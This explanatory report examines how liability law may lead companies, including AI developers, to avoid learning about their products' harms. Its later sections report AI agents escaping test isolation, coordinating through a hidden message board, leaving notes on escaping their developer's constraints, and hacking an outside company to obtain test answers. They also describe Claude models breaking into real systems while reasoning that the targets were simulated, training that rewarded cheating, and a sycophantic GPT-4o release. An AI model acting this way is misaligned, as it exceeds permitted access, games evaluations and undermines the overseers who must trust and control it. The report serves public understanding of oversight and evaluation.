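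If the company loses electronic records after that point, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits how a federal judge can respond. The rule, rewritten in 2015, applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavorable to the company or deciding the case against it. Before 2015, some courts allowed that assumption when a company was merely negligent.

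These rules give a company the most freedom to delete records about hazards that no outsider has noticed. For example, a developer facing lawsuits over self-harm must keep its records on self-harm, but it can usually continue deleting messages about a danger that nobody has complained about.

Neither section 1519 nor Rule 37(e) requires anyone to create a record, partly because such a duty would be hard to enforce. A deleted email leaves traces, such as the recipient's copy or a server log, so a judge can often work out what is missing. To penalize a company for a warning that nobody wrote, a judge would have to decide who should have written it and what it should have contained. A general duty to write down every concern would also have no obvious limit. Regulators impose narrower duties. Doctors who run drug trials must prepare a case history for each participant, and in 2021 JPMorgan's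 brokerage arm paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $125 million for failing to keep business messages sent on personal devices. AI developers have no general duty of this kind.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system was a middle case between writing nothing and destroying records. If employees turned a chat's history off, the system deleted their messages after 24 hours. In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, a critic's collection of court filings, Edelman summarizes a motion by states suing Google over advertising. The states cite a 2008 memo in which Google mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters" and announced that chats would be off the record. They infer that Google made the change because of those matters. The Justice Department presented evidence that a program called "Communicate with Care" trained employees to hold sensitive conversations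 with history off.

Google kept the system running after the antitrust suits began. In the case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that Rule 37(e) doesn't demand perfection. It added that the plaintiffs hadn't explained why chats would contain evidence missing from the huge number of emails and other documents it had handed over. Judge James Donato was unpersuaded. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes his finding that Google left each employee to decide which chats to keep and never monitored those decisions.

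Donato later found that Google's failure was intentional. He told jurors that they could, but didn't have to, assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes him as calling this "a reasonable and proportionate remedy." The jury found for Epic in December 2023. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict, since Epic had plenty of other evidence.

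Two other judges imposed no sanction. One of them, Judge Amit Mehta, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized internet search. He warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and preserve evidence does so at its own peril, and that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one," according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024).

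Google avoided sanctions in the next case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had monopolized parts of the online advertising market. Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech* quotes her as saying that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence, and its misuse of privilege, might well deserve sanctions. She saw no need for them because the evidence she had was enough to find Google liable. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reports that she added that she wasn't condoning the loss of the chats.

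This reasoning makes sense if the purpose of a sanction is to repair the harm to the plaintiff, who had won anyway, but the sanction is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company faces damages of 100, with a 70% chance of losing if the jury reads its chats and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its expected cost is 70 if it keeps the chats. If it deletes them and the judge's instruction brings the chance of losing back to 70%, the company is no worse off than if it had kept them. If judges give the instruction only half the time, deletion cuts the expected cost to 50. Even if judges punished deletion by ruling for the plaintiff outright, the company would gain by deleting unless they did so in more than 57% of cases. This calculation leaves out the risks that jurors may imagine something worse than the chats contained and that the company may damage its reputation with the judge.

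An employee who phones a colleague avoids all of this. Google's practice was risky for the company because the messages briefly existed.

### What an AI developer's records can show

Training employees to write carefully does not affect many of an AI developer's most revealing records, because software produces them. An evaluation log contains a test's questions and the model's answers. An agent transcript lists each step an AI agent took during a task. A developer can therefore have a detailed record of dangerous behavior that no employee has read. It would be hard to prove that the developer actually knew of the danger, but much easier to argue that it should have known, since the evidence was in its own files.

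These records also take up a lot of storage and may contain users' private conversations, so a developer can have legitimate reasons to delete them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

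Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at a particular stage, may matter most to someone injured by a hazard the developer never studied. An expert who has the right checkpoint and the original instructions, settings and software tools could run the missing test and help show what it would have found. If a behavior occurs once in a thousand runs, the expert would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer could also use a surviving checkpoint to argue under Rule 37(e) that lost logs are replaceable, but that argument fails if the checkpoint is gone too.

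State officials asked for most of these materials after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues listed eleven kinds of record for OpenAI to preserve, including everything about the unreleased model involved, any earlier intrusions, and any concerns or recommendations about safeguards for testing. They also want notes that, according to press reports, an agent left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. They cite reports that OpenAI's evaluations generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

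The letter warns that OpenAI could face sanctions if it fails to preserve the records and litigation follows, but it isn't a court order. Its main legal effect is to set a date after which OpenAI can't plausibly deny that it expected litigation, though a judge could decide that the duty to preserve records began in July, when OpenAI learned what its agent had done. The officials also asked OpenAI to stop the evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it shows that it can run them safely. They worry that the tests themselves are dangerous, but pausing them would also stop them from producing new records of what OpenAI's models can do.

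Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) went further by requiring OpenAI to state who destroyed each relevant document that no longer exists, and when, how and why. OpenAI must also produce earlier versions of each document it hands over. In addition, it must identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, whether or not in writing. Investigators can then question those employees, which partly defeats the practice of keeping warnings oral. The demand can reveal oral warnings only if somebody at OpenAI remembers the conversations and reports them honestly.

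### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives companies a different reason to keep and produce evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on what its maker knew. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* presents the directive's disclosure rules as a remedy for manufacturers' information advantage.

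Under Article 9, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court doesn't have to find that the company meant to deprive anyone of evidence, as an American judge must before imposing the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e).

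To rebut the presumption, the manufacturer must prove that its product was safe enough. Suppose our developer has a damaging report and a 70% chance of losing if it discloses the report. Withholding it is worthwhile only if the developer could rebut the presumption more than 30% of the time, probably without the tests that would be its best evidence. The claimant must still show an injury covered by the directive, such as medically recognized psychological harm, but not loneliness by itself. If the defect typically causes that kind of injury, the court also presumes causation.

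Ignorance is also a poor defense. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. For software that the manufacturer still controls, that includes knowledge gained after release. A developer that never ran a loneliness trial couldn't use this defense if existing methods would have revealed the harm. (Countries may remove the defense for some products.)

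The directive is less effective against a company that never created the evidence. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that ran no tests can truthfully answer a disclosure order by saying it has none. The claimant would then have to use another part of Article 10, under which a court presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Court-ordered disclosure could introduce the American habit of careful writing to countries where claimants previously had little access to internal documents. Companies there should be less tempted to adopt it, since the directive provides for compensation and adds nothing if the company knew about the danger.

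The directive also does not mention records that a company deleted before the claim. National courts will have to decide whether such a company has failed to disclose evidence or no longer has it at its disposal.

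## Do people and companies in fact avoid knowledge of harm?

The law can give a company a reason not to investigate a risk, but companies don't necessarily act on that reason, and a company that hasn't studied a risk seldom explains why. Laboratory experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers can offer people free information about the harm they might do and count how many turn it down.

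### Laboratory evidence

Most of these experiments use a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. A player chooses between option A, which pays the player $6, and option B, which pays $5. In one version, an anonymous partner gets $1 from A and $5 from B, so a generous player gives up $1 to make the partner $4 better off. In the other version, the partner's payments are swapped, so A is better for both. A coin toss picks the version, and the player can find out which by clicking a button.

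Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that 74% of players chose the generous option when they knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's. When players had to click to find out, only 37% of those facing the same conflict chose the generous option. About half of the players facing the conflict never clicked, and all of them took the $6.

Clicking takes a little effort, so some players may have skipped it out of laziness rather than to avoid knowing. Larson and Capra ran a version in which players had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the partner's payments, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The share of generous choices fell from 78% to 22%. The drop is large, but only 27 people in the experiment made decisions.

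*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Generosity was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when researchers provided it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and a co-author, Margarita Leib, describe this as a fall from 55% to 39%.

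Vu and Leib think many participants wanted an excuse to be selfish. Their main evidence is that people who asked for the information were seven points more generous than people who received it automatically. If everyone who stayed ignorant had merely overlooked the button, the two groups should have behaved alike. But the gap could also arise because people who always take the larger payment have no reason to click, since the information wouldn't change their choice.

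Selfish people can't account for all the ignorance. If 62% of those who asked were generous, compared with 55% of people in general, then about 45% of those who stayed ignorant would have been generous had they known the facts. Some of them may have wanted an excuse. Others may not have been paying attention, a possibility Vu and Leib acknowledge they can't rule out.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) separates avoidance meant to protect one's image from avoidance for other reasons. In the control condition, the money that would have gone to the player goes to a third person instead. The player gains nothing from either option and so needs no excuse. Players who still avoid the information must have some other reason, such as confusion, laziness or a dislike of choosing between people. If 40% avoided the information in the ordinary game and 30% did so in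 the control, for example, a wish to protect their image would explain a quarter of the avoidance. In four studies with 4,626 subjects, Exley and Kessler concluded that it explained at most 19% to 34%. The published version (2023), with 6,421 subjects, also gives image a smaller role than one might have expected.

People do avoid knowledge of harm to protect their image, but most of the avoidance in this game probably has other causes. The avoidance also depends heavily on how researchers present the choice. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant across 14 studies. In one experiment, the rate dropped sharply when players had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and dropped again when the game revealed the payments unless they objected. A few experiments, including some with Norwegian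 participants, found no effect.

The sensitivity to defaults may be the most useful result for thinking about companies. Ignorance is usually a company's default, because a study happens only if someone proposes it and someone else pays for it. Some executives may therefore remain ignorant without deciding to.

In other respects, the game is a poor model of a company. The information is free, immediate and certain, whereas a trial of a chatbot may cost millions and end inconclusively. The player decides alone, while in a company one person may suspect a harm, another control the budget and a third advise on lawsuits. Most importantly, nobody punishes a player who learns the truth and takes the $6 anyway. The experiments are anonymous, so players are mainly protecting their opinion of themselves. Managers may want to protect theirs too, but the experiments can't show how managers would respond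 to the prospect of punitive damages.

### The untested chemicals

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) makes the best-known argument that liability keeps an industry ignorant. Someone who sues a manufacturer over a cancer that developed decades after exposure to its chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. If the manufacturer hasn't done that research, probably nobody has, and the claim fails. If it has, the results may prove the victim's case and support punitive damages. Wagner concludes that a rational manufacturer won't do the research.

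The chemical industry hadn't looked much for harm, at least in public. In 1984 the National Research Council published a study of how thoroughly companies and others had tested seven groups of substances. It found enough research for a complete health assessment of about 18% of drugs and drug ingredients, but of none of the ordinary industrial chemicals it examined. It estimated that no toxicity information existed for roughly 80% of the 48,500 or so industrial chemicals in commerce.

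Drug makers also face lawsuits, so liability alone can't explain why they tested more than chemical makers did. The obvious difference is that regulators required drug makers to test before selling, while chemical makers had no such general duty. Wagner describes several reasons why chemical makers might not have tested voluntarily even if nobody could sue them. By 1996, testing one chemical for cancer risk cost $2 million to $4 million. Customers assumed that products were safe and wouldn't pay extra for proof. A company that showed that a chemical was safe also helped every competitor that sold it. Managers could expect to have changed jobs before a slow-acting hazard caused trouble.

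Cost was a concern for some companies. Monsanto's chief executive had said that the company took the lead in testing, but Monsanto later objected when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted two screening tests on several of its chemicals. The agency estimated that the tests would cost $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical, which Monsanto called burdensome.

Comparing different kinds of harm is one way to separate fear of liability from cost as reasons not to test. If a chemical poisons people immediately, they can often show what hurt them without the manufacturer's research, so ignorance does little to protect the manufacturer. Ignorance protects it much more if the chemical causes cancer twenty years later. Wagner's theory therefore predicts plenty of tests for immediate harm and few for delayed harm.

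*Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found roughly this pattern. It sampled 100 chemicals at random from those that companies made or imported in large volumes and that regulators had already singled out for attention. Over 90% had a public test for acute toxicity, which usually checks whether a single dose kills. More than half had no public test for the effects of long exposure. Wagner's theory is not the only explanation, because tests of long exposure also take longer and cost more, so a company that cared only about its budget would have behaved the same way.

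Wagner also collected data on 43 little-studied chemicals. The number of patents that mentioned a chemical, a rough measure of commercial innovation, had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies on it (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This suggests that companies didn't test a chemical more as they found more uses for it. Their motive is hard to infer, because weak demand for safety research would have the same result.

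A second, far stronger correlation (0.94) was between the number of published court opinions about a chemical and the number of studies of its effects on people. Wagner considers this compelling evidence that the law penalizes research. But lawsuits also attract scientists and funding, as happened with Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and chemicals that reach many people will tend to produce more lawsuits and more studies. At least 95% of the human studies had authors at universities or research institutes, so the correlation is mostly evidence of what happens to a company when somebody else investigates.

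Still, the history of the drug Bendectin may lead a manufacturer to avoid research even if it believes its product is safe, because a misleading result could cost it nearly as much as a true one. Claims over Bendectin multiplied after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. Scientists later came to agree that the drug was at most a weak cause of them, but by then its maker had withdrawn it.

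Wagner concedes that nobody can prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid research. Part of the problem is that courts in every state have put the burden of proving causation on victims for more than a century, so researchers can't compare American companies that faced this rule with similar ones that didn't.

### What companies did after a warning

Individual cases can provide better evidence of motive, because they show what a company did once it had reason to worry. Wagner recounts several from court records. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of relatively serious problems from women who had used its tampons. When it could, the company checked whether a customer's remaining tampons met its manufacturing specifications, but by the time of a later trial it still had not studied whether tampons were connected with vaginal infections. In 1980, federal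 investigators identified the bacterium behind toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness linked to tampon use, only about a month into their second study.

The speed of that work weakens any defense based on cost or scientific difficulty. However, the investigators had reports of illness from across the country, while a manufacturer with 150 complaints among millions of customers may have thought there was nothing to find. Johnson & Johnson's experts told the court that no study had proved that tampons caused the syndrome. The company benefited from the lack of research, but that doesn't prove it avoided research to gain that advantage.

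The case of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, is more incriminating. Its maker, A.H. Robins, had been selling it for nearly three years when the project's coordinator wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how the uterus affected it. In 1987 the Supreme Court of Kansas upheld punitive damages against Robins, citing evidence that the company had commissioned studies and then dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavorable. A company that stops research to save money should be about as likely to stop it after a good result as after a bad one, so Robins was apparently trying to avoid bad news. But bad news would have hurt its sales as well as its position in court, so this pattern doesn't show how much the fear of lawsuits contributed.

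### Did the chemical industry know more than it published?

Studies of the testing gap counted public data. Roe and colleagues found that 71% of the chemicals they sampled lacked the minimum public data for a preliminary health screening, but they acknowledge that manufacturers undoubtedly had private results as well. Wagner doubts that secret testing was widespread, because companies had seen what happened to others whose hidden research became public. This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

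Later work confirmed the gap in toxicity data but didn't explain it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps* reports that a 1998 EPA study found no toxicity information for 43% of high-volume chemicals and a full basic set for only 7%. These figures don't show how much had changed since 1984, because the studies defined adequate data differently.

The 1998 study helped persuade the EPA to ask chemical companies to fill the gap voluntarily. The program covered about 2,800 chemicals, and companies could submit either new tests or existing information (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012, *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*). Some of what looked like ignorance may therefore have been only a failure to publish or compile results.

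The companies' willingness to take part also counts against the strongest version of Wagner's theory. If every test helped plaintiffs, few companies would have volunteered. But they were under public pressure, and a basic screening test is less dangerous in court than a study of sick workers. They were also slow. Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* describes the program as still "limping toward the finish line" more than two and a half years after the industry's 2004 deadline.

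Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, adds that a company that assesses its own harm may face additional regulation, which gives it another reason not to look that has little to do with victims' lawsuits. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. The data on chemicals justify concern that the law did too little to encourage testing, but they are much weaker evidence that the law caused companies to avoid testing.

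### Meta's halted and refused studies

Meta's internal documents show such decisions more closely than the chemical data do. A filing by school districts and other plaintiffs, made public in November 2025, describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury. Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

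The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. They quote a researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesperson argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better after leaving it, and that this did not show Facebook's actual effects.

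This objection is scientifically reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and their expectations can influence their answers. But a researcher who wanted the answer could have asked participants about their expectations beforehand, or compared them with people who gave up a different app. Dropping the question because the first method was imperfect is harder to justify, especially after an unfavorable result.

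Other research complicates the story. Also in 2020, Meta cooperated with academics led by the economist Hunt Allcott and others on much larger experiments, in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the American presidential election. Their results on mood, which appeared in 2025, showed small improvements of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Meta was therefore willing to have people deactivate their accounts for research, and to let outsiders publish what they found. This makes it less likely that Meta was avoiding all knowledge of the subject. It also makes the objection to the method less convincing as a reason to stop, since the larger experiments had the same weakness. (Their main subject was politics, so Meta may not have expected the findings on mood to attract attention.)

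If the plaintiffs have described the documents fairly, Project Mercury is reasonably good evidence that Meta chose not to pursue an unwelcome finding. It is weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason, because Meta could equally have feared bad publicity or new regulation. Meta also wasn't literally ignorant after it stopped the project, since its researchers already had the first result.

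Refusing to start a study would be closer to true ignorance. Documents unsealed in October 2026 reportedly show that Meta turned down internal requests for research on teenagers' health. Meta has generally answered such accusations by saying that for more than a decade it has listened to parents and researched the most important issues. Both accounts could be true, since researchers at a large company usually propose more studies than it can run.

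A court would need to know more about each request to learn why Meta refused it. A high price or an unworkable design would support an innocent explanation, particularly if Meta also turned down similar proposals on subjects that carried no legal risk. A legal review shortly before the refusal would suggest a legal motive. The lawyers' messages in the privilege dispute are better evidence of such a motive than the refusals alone, but they mostly concern changes to research that staff had already planned or carried out.

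The most revealing case would be a company that refused to let its research department run a study but agreed to run it through a law firm. Cost, weak demand and scientific doubt could hardly explain the refusal, because they would apply equally to both versions of the study. The tobacco industry's special projects and the breach investigations without written reports come closest, but in both cases the companies were already investigating. How often fear of liability prevents an investigation from starting remains unknown, because researchers can't observe a refusal when a company never considers a study.

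## Do AI developers avoid looking for risks?

AI developers publish much more about their products' faults than chemical or tobacco companies did. When a leading developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which describes how the model performed in tests, including tests for dangerous behavior. Anthropic has used these cards to report misconduct by its Claude models. One model justified joining a price-fixing scheme in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Developers still publish such reports, even though the Florida Attorney General has already used a sentence from one by OpenAI as evidence of what that company knew.

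### Two companies report their own accidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI published a longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a hacking test on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and most of them were copies of a research model that the company never meant to release. They found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, reached the internet through it, and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model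 had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the server failed on 4 July, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the board, so they had the server repaired and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone deliberately withheld the team's observation from them. But the team's knowledge would normally count as OpenAI's, so the company has in effect published evidence that it had notice of the problem.

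OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model, using a monitor it had improved with what it learned from the attack. It found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had rewarded them. A plaintiff could argue that the company should have checked sooner.

Anthropic disclosed three accidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. An outside firm had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff realized that their search had missed some runs, including one from January with a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about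 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew part of Anthropic's earlier explanation of the break-ins. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that its targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic could have left its milder explanation in place. In the worst case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had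 no solution within the permitted systems. It seems nobody had thought of such a test, rather than that somebody had avoided it.

OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candor than it seems, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Suppose an investigation costs a company 10 if it admits the attack, and 30 if it stays silent and someone traces the attack to it. Staying silent is the better choice only if the chance of being traced is below one in three, and the chance was probably much higher after a large intrusion into a technology company. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence, since it found the break-ins by searching its own records and one of them was seven months old. But such accidents were already in the news when it made its first announcement, and a later leak would have been embarrassing.

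### What disclosure cost OpenAI

Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, and Alabama subpoenaed it later in August. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, served a subpoena too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

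Some of this would have happened anyway. A coalition of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for documents in June, before the attack, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. Once Hugging Face had called in law enforcement, OpenAI was likely to face questions whether or not it volunteered information.

Officials are also investigating the tests themselves. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release. A developer could respond by isolating its tests properly, which is presumably what Bonta wants, or by running fewer of them.

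OpenAI's disclosures don't seem to have slowed in the following weeks. On 30 September, after Alabama's subpoena and with California's investigation under way, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. The models had bypassed security in some cases and disrupted a website or service in others. Anthropic published a follow-up on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and said in September that it was setting up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models' behavior.

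This is only limited reassurance. A company under subpoena expects investigators to get many of its records anyway, so it loses less by volunteering them. Nobody can count the incidents that companies found and kept quiet. Two months is also a short time to judge the effect of investigations that may last years.

Before the attack, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* to limit the liability of companies that give researchers access to records of how their products behave in use. They compared this with the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued by customers for doing so. The proposal covers data shared with researchers and auditors, so it would not obviously protect a public confession like OpenAI's.

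### What companies publish about products in use

Strauss and colleagues made the proposal because they had found little published research on how AI products affect their users. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched all the titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician" or "addictive."

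Each paper counted toward institutions in proportion to their share of its authors, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers, including 67 (4%) on the high-risk areas. The universities published 3,578 papers, including 217 (6%) on those areas. The table gives the counts by subject and as percentages of each group's total.

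| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
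| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

None of the papers on behavior covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, although lawsuits had already accused the chatbot company Character.AI of encouraging self-harm among teenagers attached to its bots.

Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy about such data "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure." They point out that a company's logs may show bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. This is a reasonable explanation for withholding logs, but they didn't test it against others. They also blame the influence of researchers who worry more about catastrophic risks than about present harms.

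The comparison with universities is evidence against litigation as the main cause. Universities don't get sued when ChatGPT makes someone lonely, yet their researchers wrote about behavioral harms about as rarely as companies did. If companies had covered all the high-risk areas at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 papers instead of 67. The comparison is imperfect, though, because universities lack the companies' records of real conversations and might have studied these harms much more with access to them.

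Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the pattern across subjects very well either. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, even though a false statement about a person or faulty code can lead to a legal claim. Customers notice and dislike those errors. Companies trailed universities most on medicine and misinformation, where the harm often reaches people other than the customer.

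A keyword search can also miss relevant work. OpenAI and MIT published their studies of loneliness and emotional dependence in March 2025, at the end of the period, and neither abstract uses the words that counted as behavioral. The search also can't find research that companies did but didn't publish, and this limitation matters most for a theory about what they choose not to learn.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI published the estimate two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. The lawsuit didn't stop the company from measuring the harm, and may have encouraged it to do so.

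### When staff discourage a study, or nobody proposes one

Cases of AI developers steering staff away from studying a harm are hard to document. WIRED reported in December 2025, relying partly on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy. An economist who had left the company told colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for OpenAI. OpenAI said that its economists do rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption. If the allegation is true, fear of bad publicity or new regulation is a more plausible explanation than liability, since a worker who loses a job to automation has no obvious claim against the developer.

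The case of a failed OpenAI update is better documented but less incriminating. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of excessive flattery for some time, but that no pre-release test measured it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and a trial with users looked good.

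A developer that wanted to stay ignorant might have behaved the same way. But OpenAI published the criticism of itself and said it would add the missing test, which suggests the earlier gap was an oversight. Some people also liked the model partly because it flattered them, so the company had a commercial reason not to look closely even if no user could ever sue.

The messages from Meta's lawyers remain the clearest documentary evidence of legal advice shaping research at a company that develops AI, but they concern teenagers on Instagram, not AI models.

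### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator could look for risks that a developer would prefer not to find. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for METR. Access during development matters because some dangerous models are never released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

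In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information might help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

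In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help rival developers. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

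By contrast, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier METR exercise covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions except those it noted. The later report covered a subject of particular interest to competitors, so commercial secrecy is a believable reason for the difference. But a rule protecting commercial secrets may also cover a fact that would help a plaintiff. METR's right to describe what is missing makes the rule harder to abuse, although readers still can't check the evidence.

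OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators employee-like access. In November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
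- METR is to examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

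OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information and to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

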